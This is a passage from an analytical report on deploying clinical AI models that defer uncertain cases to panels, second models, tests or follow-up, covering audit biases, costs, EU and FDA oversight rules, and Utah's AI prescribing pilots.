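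They also prove that this bias doesn't affect the results for cleared patients, as long as the model influences treatment only through its alerts. In the example, 97.5% of the cleared patients avoid shock in every row. This makes the cleared group the best place to look for deterioration. The assumption fails if doctors give those patients less care than before because there is no alert.

Treatment decisions can also make a wrong prediction look right, such as when doctors withdraw life support from patients they expect to die. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who should receive ECMO, in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. The hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient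 with failing lungs a 9% chance, so she doesn't receive ECMO and dies. After the developers retrain the model on such cases, it gives the next patient like her a 0% chance. The hospital would then never learn whether ECMO had improved enough to save these patients.

### Lost patients and cancers that nobody could have seen

The patients who remain in a hospital's records may differ from those who leave. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will soon need to return to hospital. The model's recommendations partly determine who has follow-up appointments, and its reputation may lead patients to join or leave the hospital system. A registry can supply outcomes for many of the patients who leave, but few conditions have registries as complete as those for cancer.

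An outcome may also have several possible causes. When a woman in MASAI's AI group had an interval cancer, the model might have scored her mammogram too low for a second reading, the radiologist might have dismissed the model's correct mark, or a consensus meeting might have cleared her. The tumour might also have been invisible on the mammogram or not yet present. An audit can separate the human decisions from the model's errors only if the software recorded every step.

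*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even when looking for signs of cancer, radiologists saw them in only 37 cases (31%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classified only 8 of 46 cases (17%) as clear misses. If most interval cancers are invisible at screening, even a serious decline in reading accuracy may raise the total number of interval cancers only slightly. An audit would detect the decline more easily if it counted visible misses separately, but experts would have to judge which cancers were visible, so the reference standard would again depend partly on their opinion.

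### Ways to reduce the bias and the delay

A hospital can remove the bias that treatment causes by hiding the model's alerts for randomly chosen patients and recording what happens to them. EAGLE, the trial of ECG alerts, did something similar for its usual-care group. In the septic-shock example, a hospital that hid the alerts for 1,000 patients would correctly measure the model's sensitivity as 80%. But if treatment prevents half the cases it targets, 40 of those patients would go into septic shock that an alert could have prevented.

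Withholding alerts is therefore easiest to justify before anyone knows whether they help. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding them becomes harder to defend once the model is part of standard care. They propose estimating the effect of treatment separately and adding back the events it prevented. If the audit records 60 shocks, 40 of which the model flagged, and treatment after alerts is known to have prevented another 40, the model's true sensitivity is (40 + 40)/100, or 80%. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Outside a randomised trial, that estimate can be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records.

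Early proxy outcomes shorten the delay. After 80,000 women had joined MASAI, Lång and colleagues checked whether AI-supported screening was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, the lowest rate they considered safe. It had found 6.1, compared with 5.1 for double reading, so the trial continued. The check could have revealed a severe drop in detection years before the interval cancer results. But a procedure that found 3.1 cancers per 1,000 would have passed, despite finding about 39% fewer than double reading.

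Software can also produce provisional labels from later medical reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Hospital staff then investigate the discrepancies. This is fast, but it only checks the imaging model against radiologists' opinions. The language model can also misread a report, so someone has to audit the labels.

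A hospital can re-examine a random sample of cleared cases. Suppose the nodule model clears 10,000 patients, and the hospital rescans 500 of them and finds three cancers. Each rescanned patient represents 20 cleared patients, so the estimate is 60 missed cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 175. The range is wide, but without the sample the hospital would have no estimate until cancers started to appear.

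The hospital could split the same 500 scans between 250 of the 1,000 patients just below the model's cut-off and 250 of the other 9,000. To estimate the total number of missed cancers, it would count each cancer found in the first group as four and each one in the second as 36. It would probably find more of the missed cancers this way, while still checking the patients the model rates as lowest risk. Asking a radiologist to reread the old images would be cheaper than scanning patients again, but the radiologist could repeat the original mistake.

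### How hospital records exposed a weak sepsis model

The best-known case of outcome data exposing a model's faults involves Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software. Hundreds of US hospitals were using its model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sepsis develops quickly and affects many inpatients, so researchers could test the model with far fewer patients and a much shorter wait than a cancer audit requires.

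Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, the model ranked patients by risk correctly 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's documentation. Guessing would achieve 50%. The researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, so detecting sepsis that doctors already knew about did not count in the model's favor.

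The two sides also defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Hospitals submit these codes to get paid, and the codes depend on what doctors recognised and wrote down. Follow-up can therefore mislead if the audit defines the outcome poorly.

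Later studies found that the model's performance varied greatly between hospitals, which a single audit in Michigan couldn't have shown. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83% on the same ranking measure. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

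Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version trains on each hospital's own data and uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Both changes address weaknesses the audits had found. In February 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, but it produced many alerts and few were correct, so most hospitals would still find it hard to use without changes.

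The new version's inputs include the medicines a patient has received. If a doctor who suspects sepsis has already started antibiotics, the score may rise because of that decision. A hospital auditing this version should therefore count only scores from before treatment, as the Michigan researchers did.

Most of the delay in this case came after the outcomes were known. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) dates the Michigan hospital stays to between December 2018 and October 2019. The results appeared 20 months after the last stay, and the model's second version followed 17 months after that. The four-system study of that version came three years later. A hospital that automatically linked its stored scores to outcomes could have seen the first version's poor results within months.

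### What follow-up can do for the patient who is still waiting

Even an automatic audit comes too late to help the patients whose outcomes it counts. An hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A doctor who is unsure about a feverish patient needs a blood test or another examination at once and can't wait to see whether the model was right. In MASAI, the 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group were all diagnosed at least a year before the trial's final results appeared.

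Waiting can safely settle an individual case if the disease grows slowly and someone is certain to check the patient again in time. The 62-year-old woman with the lung nodule might be able to wait three months for another scan, but only if the hospital books it and makes sure she attends. From an audit, the hospital could learn how often similar nodules turned out to be cancer and whether it should send the next patient straight for a biopsy. It could then correct the system for later patients, though this would be too late to help a woman already sent home because of the model's error.

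## Studies of cost, delay and capacity

A hospital needs each target's price and delay to apply the expected-loss rule. Published studies give rough figures for both, though mostly from care in which no model had deferred the case. They also indicate which targets a hospital could expand if its model deferred more cases.

### Panels cost mostly clinicians' time

Most of the cost evidence on panels comes from tumour boards, regular meetings where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and nurses plan the care of cancer patients. *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, a systematic review, found only five studies in 14 years that measured what these meetings cost. In a British study, discussing one patient cost £133 on average and ranged from £32 to £313. In a Swedish study, it cost €212, and physicians' time made up 84% of that.

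Smaller panels can be cheaper. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had pairs of specialists review 300 cases from a Johannesburg public hospital. They estimate that reviewing each case cost about $40, or $2 at Nigerian public-sector salaries. A consensus discussion of a mammogram costs €5.40 at a Swedish hospital, according to Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*.

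Tumour boards spend little time on each patient, but many people attend. *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* reports averages of two and a half to three and a half minutes per patient in three cancer teams. *Cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, which covers the same teams, reports that the average meeting lasts 1 hour 55 minutes, with nine core members discussing 33 patients. That comes to about 31 minutes of staff time per patient, excluding preparation.

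Longer lists may also make the discussion worse. Incomplete sentences and interruptions roughly doubled in the second half of meetings, according to the tumour-board review. When a specialist is absent, the team may postpone the case or make a recommendation it later has to change. In one study, evaluating a patient took 39 days with in-person meetings and 23 with virtual ones.

### Second models are cheap until they raise false alarms

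*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of running models from 2026 through simulated consultations, in which the model questions a patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. The cost ranged from $0.02 per case for GPT-5.6 Luna to $1.09 for GPT-6 Astra. More expensive models did not reliably perform better. Astra met all the requirements in 24.3% of cases, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 29.4% at $0.30 per case.

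Using one model several times can also be inexpensive. In *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026), a system that calls a model five times per patient cost about $0.10.

These prices leave out the people and computer systems needed to use the model. For AI in British breast screening, *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) adds £3.89 per mammogram for computing, governance and staff to a licence fee of £2.02.

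False alarms can cost far more. In the earlier lung-nodule example, a second model that checked 1,000 ordinary scans would raise about 95 false alarms. Discussing each one at the Swedish price of €5.40 would add about €0.50 per scan. Doing further tests for each one at €371, the figure Lyth and colleagues give for a breast-screening recall, would add about €35 per scan. On deferred scans, the same model would raise about 59 false alarms per 1,000, and the tests would add about €22 per scan.

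A hospital can easily buy more answers from a model, but the model may not be able to process every case. The Claude models that Bassett and colleagues tested in October 2025 accepted at most 100 images per request, so they returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of cases. The ten models in the study also tended to do well or badly on the same patients, especially if the models came from the same company.

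### Tests can set off further procedures

Hill and Roadevin use NHS prices of £68 for an ultrasound, £373 to £400 for a biopsy and £392 for an MRI scan. ScreenTrustMRI found one cancer per 16 women scanned, and at that MRI price its scans would cost about £6,100 per cancer found. In the DENSE trial, which selected women by breast density, the scans would cost about £24,000 per cancer found. Neither figure includes the cost of the biopsies that followed.

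Economic evaluations of ECG alerts are also fairly favourable. *An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Early Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* cites a US estimate that screening everyone at 65 with an AI-read ECG would cost $43,351 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equal to one year in full health. It also cites a Taiwanese analysis that found possible savings, especially among older patients. But both analyses model long-term benefits that trials of ECG alerts for a low ejection fraction have not yet shown.

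Older ECG screening is a reason for caution because, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, it often led to costly follow-up without a demonstrable benefit. Researchers call such a chain of further tests and treatments a cascade. For example, an odd-looking ECG might lead to a stress test and then to a catheter in the heart's arteries, even though the arteries are healthy.

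*Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* measured the extra care that followed routine tests at older Americans' annual check-ups. In the 90 days after an ECG, there were 6.1 additional events, such as tests and visits, per 100 people. Excluding hospital stays, these events cost $9.62 per person who had an ECG, or about $160 per event. Urine tests had similar effects, but thyroid tests did not lead to extra care.

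A few patients with very expensive follow-up can greatly raise the average cost. In *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population*, following up unexpected findings cost an average of 197 Swiss francs per CT scan, but one patient, who had liver surgery, accounted for 78% of the total.

Cascades can harm patients as well as raise costs. *A Just Standard* describes a UK Biobank study in which radiologists reviewed research scans of 1,000 healthy volunteers. They reported potentially serious findings in 179 people, but only 21 of them received a serious diagnosis. Many volunteers, most of whom did not have a serious condition, said that follow-up had affected their emotional wellbeing, finances or work. When radiographers first chose which scans a radiologist should check, false positives fell from 158 to 13, but this process missed 16 of the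 21 serious diagnoses.

In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, most of 991 physicians had seen cascades that harmed patients without finding anything important.

A hospital should therefore include the expected cost of a cascade in the test's cost. In the worked example, if cascades raised the biopsy's cost from 2 to 4, a biopsy would be justified at cancer risks of 6.5–50% instead of 4.3–57%.

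### Follow-up is cheap per patient but slow to start

*Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment* (Shahbaz, Harding and colleagues, 2025) reports that linking 859 people in New Zealand to government records cost NZ$20,827, or about NZ$24 per person. This excludes work such as legal review and converting the data into a usable form. Examining everyone in person would have cost NZ$116,085.

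Linkage becomes better value as the number of patients grows. Shahbaz and colleagues estimate that linkage would cost about as much as examinations for 100 people, but only a tenth as much for 5,000. A hospital that audits every case its model handles would therefore pay relatively little per case.

The delay is harder to reduce. The first dataset from each agency arrived between 96 and 854 days after the first enquiry, and collecting everything took two years and four months. After the researchers sent an agency the patients' identifiers, the first data arrived in 52 days on average, so a hospital with a standing agreement could avoid much of the wait. But outcomes also take time to reach a registry. In Britain, cancer registry data are usually complete within two years of diagnosis, according to *UK Biobank*.

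Registries may lack the staff to help. One of the eight New Zealand agencies refused because it had no capacity for the work. *Feasibility of data linkage in the PARAMEDIC trial* warns that getting approvals and data in Britain can take longer than a trial's funding lasts.

### The four alternatives side by side

The table uses the closest available figures, which come from different countries and types of patients. Cells are blank where no direct measurements appear to exist.

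| | Panel | Second model | Further test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per case | £133 on average: *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* | $0.02 to $1.09: Fang and colleagues | £68 for ultrasound, £392 for MRI: Hill and Roadevin | About NZ$24: Shahbaz and colleagues |
| Clinician time | About 31 staff minutes, calculated from *Cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* | | | About 2 staff minutes, calculated from Shahbaz and colleagues |
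| Delay | 23 days with virtual meetings, 39 in person: *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* | | Median of 53 days for a CT scan in the LungIMPACT trial | 96 to 854 days for the first data: Shahbaz and colleagues |
| Direct harm | | | False positives in 158 of 1,000 people scanned: *A Just Standard* | |
| Room to grow | Little in the UK, which has 29% too few radiologists: Hill and Roadevin | Large, but some models answered only 65% of cases: Bassett and colleagues | | Large once agreements exist, but one agency in eight refused: Shahbaz and colleagues |

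A blank under direct harm doesn't mean that an alternative is harmless, since wrong answers and delay can both hurt patients.

### Whether AI saves money in breast screening

Hill and Roadevin simulated the British screening programme with different combinations of readers. The table compares each combination with the usual two human readers. The figures are per woman invited, over her lifetime, and the last column converts QALYs into hours of full health.

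| Readers | Change in cost | QALYs gained | Hours of full health |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person and AI | −£31 | 0.00019 | 1.7 |
| AI alone | −£160 | 0.00009 | 0.8 |
| Two people and AI | +£73 | 0.00023 | 2.0 |

AI alone saved the most money, but the analysis can't rule out that it slightly worsens health. The accuracy figures for AI alone come from ScreenTrustCAD, in which human panels still decided whether to recall the women the model flagged. Adding AI to two human readers cost about £317,000 per QALY, far above the £20,000 threshold that Hill and Roadevin apply.

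The savings depend heavily on the price of a human reading, which Hill and Roadevin put at £25.11. At the Swedish pace of 29 mammograms an hour, that would be £728 per hour. The £25.11 includes an allowance for arbitration, but it is still much higher than other estimates. Lyth and colleagues estimate that a reading costs €2.70 in Sweden, or €4.80 if an outside firm does it, and say that a British reading costs about as much as the outside firm's. If they are right, AI at £5.91 per mammogram would cost more than the reading it replaces.

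In Lyth and colleagues' analysis, AI made almost no difference to the cost of screening. For 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74, it saved €20,703 in human reading costs but added €20,840 in licence fees. The overall saving of €59,320 came from treating cancers at an earlier stage.

That saving depends on Lyth and colleagues' assumption, which now looks optimistic, that every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have become an interval cancer. This roughly halved the rate of interval cancers in their model. The MASAI trial, whose early results supplied their detection rates, later found a rate only 12% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lyth and colleagues' estimated health gain of 0.0108 QALYs per woman is also more than 50 times Hill and Roadevin's estimate for one person and AI, although the two programmes screen different age groups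 at different intervals.

In a third analysis, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026) favoured keeping people involved. MIMS's *Is AI-assisted breast cancer screening cost-effective?* reports that fully automated reading might find more cancers in Singapore, but at a higher cost and with more follow-up work.

The funding of these analyses is only partly clear. Hill and Roadevin mention a funder that controls access to their code. *Theme 4*, a project list from EEPRU, a health economics unit at Sheffield, includes a similar study led by Hill, but this doesn't prove that EEPRU paid for the published one. Lunit, which makes the model Hill and Roadevin evaluated, helped fund the trial that supplied their accuracy figures. Lyth and colleagues work at Linköping University, whose hospital uses the AI product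 they studied and supplied most of the screening prices. The funding of the Singapore analysis is also unclear.

### How the deferral rate changes the choice

Suppose a service handles 100,000 cases a year and its model defers 5% of them to a panel of three clinicians. If each clinician spends ten minutes on a case, the panel needs 2,500 clinician hours a year (5,000 cases × 30 minutes). If the model defers 1%, the panel needs 500 hours.

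Suppose also that the model alone would get 3,000 cases wrong, including 2,000 of the 5,000 cases it is least certain about and 500 of the 1,000 it is least certain about. In this example, the panel is right on 80% of deferred cases and a single clinician on 65%.

| Cases deferred | Target | Clinician hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1% | One clinician | 167 | 2,850 |
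| 1% | Panel | 500 | 2,700 |
| 5% | One clinician | 833 | 2,750 |
| 5% | Panel | 2,500 | 2,000 |

If the service can spare only 600 hours a year, the panel can review 1,200 cases. At a 5% deferral rate, 3,800 patients would be waiting at the end of the first year. At 1%, the panel could review every deferred case and would leave fewer errors than one clinician reviewing five times as many cases. But the model would decide 4,000 more of its uncertain cases and get 1,500 of them wrong.

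The service could instead keep the 5% rate and use a second model to choose cases for the panel. With the rates from the lung-nodule example, the two models would disagree on about 1,330 of the 5,000 deferred cases, and the first model would be wrong on 78% of those. If the panel reviewed 1,200 of these disagreements and was still right 80% of the time, about 2,300 errors would remain. This is 400 fewer errors than with the panel at a 1% rate, but it would take 100 more clinician hours. Even at $1.09 per case, the second model would cost only about $5,500 a year.

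This arrangement would beat the panel at a 1% rate if the panel was right on more than 47% of the disputed cases. But nobody would review the roughly 3,670 cases on which the models agreed, and the models would be wrong on about 950 of them.

The number of available tests can limit the choice in the same way. With 1,000 biopsy slots a year, the service could test every deferred patient if it deferred 1% of patients, but only one in five if it deferred 5%. If biopsies were right 90% of the time, deferring 1% and testing them all would leave 2,600 errors. Deferring 5% and testing 1,000 patients on whom the two models disagreed would leave about 2,300.

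## Rules and working programmes that decide who can overrule the model

Cost, capacity and the rules about who may overrule the model all limit where a hospital can send its hard cases. Most guidance gives the job of overruling the model to the treating clinician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) argues that this shifts responsibility for a model's safety from its developers to doctors, who can't be relied on to catch its errors.

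In their example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what she judges to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have treatment he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to reassure him, document her decision and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool was right, his cancer then goes untreated for longer and she may be liable for the delay.

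Agreeing with the tool is therefore easier for her and often legally safer, whichever of them is more accurate. She could settle the question with a biopsy, but fear of liability may lead her to order too many. With the harms and prices in the earlier lung-nodule example, a biopsy was worthwhile only if the chance of cancer was above 4.3%. If she still put the chance at 1% after considering the tool's warning, a biopsy would do more to protect her from liability than to help the patient.

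*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* points out that clinicians may make hundreds of decisions a day and that most lack the statistical training to understand how a model works. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, describes clinicians changing from decision-makers into reviewers who often have little insight into how a system reached its conclusion. According to HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a summary of a viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, time pressure and automation bias (relying too much on a machine's suggestion) often lead reviewers to approve a system's output after only a cursory check.

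Duke Health's *Comment* describes a remedy from Davy van de Sande and colleagues, who want reviewers to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. A hospital could provide all of this and still get worse decisions if its reviewers see only the scan the model was given.

### The case for keeping clinicians in charge

The evidence that models do better alone still comes mostly from simulations, which is why the cardiologist Eric Topol called the *JAMA* column's claim "unproven", as Southwick reports. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also notes that tests of complex reasoning don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

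Emanuel, who co-wrote the column, told Southwick that when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline, health systems will need skilled doctors who don't rely solely on AI. Doctors who only approve a model's answers may lose the skill to work without it.

Accountability is another reason. A doctor can lose her licence or be sued for a reckless decision, and patients can ask her to explain herself, but software can't be held accountable in any of these ways.

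These are good reasons to keep clinicians responsible for a service and able to run it without the model, but weaker reasons to have a clinician approve every output. A head of radiology could be in charge without reading every scan if she decided which scans the model may settle alone, investigated its mistakes and could suspend it if necessary.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The EU's binding rules are less strict. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system.

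Article 26(2) requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, explains that these people need the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it off.

Article 14 does not require a person to confirm every medical output. It does generally require two people to verify each match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The lack of a similar rule for medicine suggests that a hospital may let a model settle some cases without individual review.

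On this reading, a panel could provide the oversight if its members had the power to overrule the model. A second model could not provide it alone, because the Act assigns oversight to natural persons, but its alarms could help them, as could evidence from a test. An outcome audit would not satisfy Article 14, because it usually comes too late to stop a particular decision. It would help with Article 72, which requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Hospitals must also monitor the systems they use and report serious incidents.

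No court has tested this reading, because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale.

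### What the FDA requires

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Under the fourth condition for the exemption, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA revised its interpretation of the law in January 2026, after critics complained that the 2022 version imposed unnecessary conditions.

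Like a single clinician, a panel can meet this condition if its members can see the reasons for a recommendation. A second model's agreement, a test result or a good audit can't, because none of them explains why the software made the recommendation.

Software that fails the condition is generally a device, and the FDA can authorise it, even for use without a clinician's review, if the evidence shows that it is safe and effective. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA described how developers of AI devices can include a performance monitoring plan in their applications. An outcome audit could therefore support an application, though it would not replace the evidence needed before sale.

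Being able to review the basis for a recommendation also does not by itself give a doctor independent evidence. The doctor can follow the system's reasoning perfectly and still not know about a symptom that nobody wrote down.

### Diabetic eye screening without a doctor's reading

In 2018 the FDA authorised a device of this kind, then called IDx-DR. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software gives a result without a doctor reading the images. Patients with a positive result are referred to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result should be screened again in a year.

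*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%. Specialist graders set the reference standard using wider photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, which the system did not have. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

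If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would refer 87 of them and 81 people without it, and send the other 13 with the disease home to wait for the next screening.

Some of the remaining obstacles are financial. In July 2026, the US government proposed a new Medicare category for software-based clinical services, including AI for diabetic retinopathy, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

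### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. In October 2025, the state signed an agreement with the company Doctronic. Its system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

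The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes each step in renewing a prescription. Patients verify their identity and photograph the label on their medicine. The system checks a prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and routine blood tests. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal to one.

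Review was to decrease in three phases. Physicians would check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They would then review 5% to 10% of all renewals each month. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since changed the first phase to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. It also removed two drugs from the list.

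In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That was a reasonable defence of the first phase, but the later phases are meant to end the review of every decision.

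Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. For every 1,000 requests, the AI therefore recommended about 720 renewals, of which the first physician queried about 65 and neither physician approved about 22. When the AI declined to renew for clinical reasons, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

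The 97% figure probably makes the system look better than it is. The second physician seems to have seen only the renewals the first had queried, so she could clear a doubtful renewal but not catch one the first had wrongly approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they used the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about fainting spells, the reviewers might not have known about them.

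The state has taken up both problems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the AI should have to use the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the licensing board, lists better health-record requirements and outside validation of the data among the pilot's improvements.

According to the same slides, physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether patients' blood pressure stayed under control. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. Outside testers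 who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses.

The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the state must decide whether to extend it. The state doesn't appear to have announced an extension or a move to the second phase.

Every renewal carries a physician's name, and patients can still sue if they are harmed. But under the agreement, the licensing division won't take action for unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. A physician who never sees a case can't recognise an error in it. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the state's assurance in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that licensing standards are "untouched".

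### A panel for the first acne prescriptions

Utah approved a more ambitious pilot in October 2026, in which an app from Nolla Health can start treatment as well as renew it. The app diagnoses acne from photographs of the face and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, physicians will check prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. They will then check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

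During the first stage, two physicians must review every prescription, according to Holland & Knight. To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are reasons to send a patient to a physician, such as pregnancy. A serious harmful event must be reported within 24 hours and returns the service to full review. The licensing board chose a physician to oversee the reviews. No results appear to have been published yet.

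The hard-stop rule is sensible, but a small trial can't test it well. If five of the first 100 patients have a reason to stop and the AI misses such reasons one time in five, it still has a 33% chance of catching all five.

### Which alternatives allow meaningful oversight

The table applies the four conditions of meaningful oversight to each deferral target used on its own.

| Deferral target | Independent evidence | Can recognise an error | Can act before harm | Answers for the decision |
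|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | Only with information the model lacks | Less often if the model is more accurate | Usually | Yes |
| Panel | Not if it reads the same record or scan | More often than one clinician, if members make different mistakes | If it meets in time | Yes, if the hospital names who is responsible |
| Second model | Only if it uses different data | Some errors, but not those both models make | Can raise an alarm quickly | No |
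| Further test | Yes | Often, but tests can be wrong | If the result arrives in time | No |
| Patient follow-up | Yes | Often, once the outcome is known | Sometimes for a slow-growing disease, otherwise only for later patients | Only if the hospital names someone |

None of the alternatives meets all four conditions alone, so a hospital has to combine them. For example, if two models disagree about a lung nodule, the disagreement is useful only if someone is responsible for responding to it. That person can order a biopsy, but must also have the authority to act on the result, even if it contradicts the model or a senior colleague.

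Doctronic has the same problem. If a blood test shows that a patient's kidneys are failing, the system can't lower the dose of his medicine, so a physician must receive the result and have the authority to change the treatment. In EAGLE, the ECG trial, about half of flagged patients in the alert group never had the recommended echocardiogram. More of them might have had it if a technician or nurse had the authority to book the test, with a doctor still responsible for treatment.

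### The mistakes a model doesn't send for review

If a model chooses which cases to defer, reviewers don't see the mistakes it makes confidently. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 cases a year, deferring the 5,000 least certain cases sent the panel 2,000 of the model's 3,000 errors. Even a perfect panel would leave the other 1,000 uncorrected, and the panel's records would not show that they had happened.

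Reviewers could look for those errors in a random 1% of the 95,000 cases the model kept, as in an outcome audit. Those 950 cases would contain about ten errors.

But the reviewers make mistakes too. If they were right on 98% of these easier cases, they would wrongly dispute about 19 of the model's 940 correct answers, nearly twice the number of real errors. The service should therefore settle disputed cases with a test or follow-up where it can. It should also test a few undisputed cases, since the reviewers and the model may have made the same mistake.

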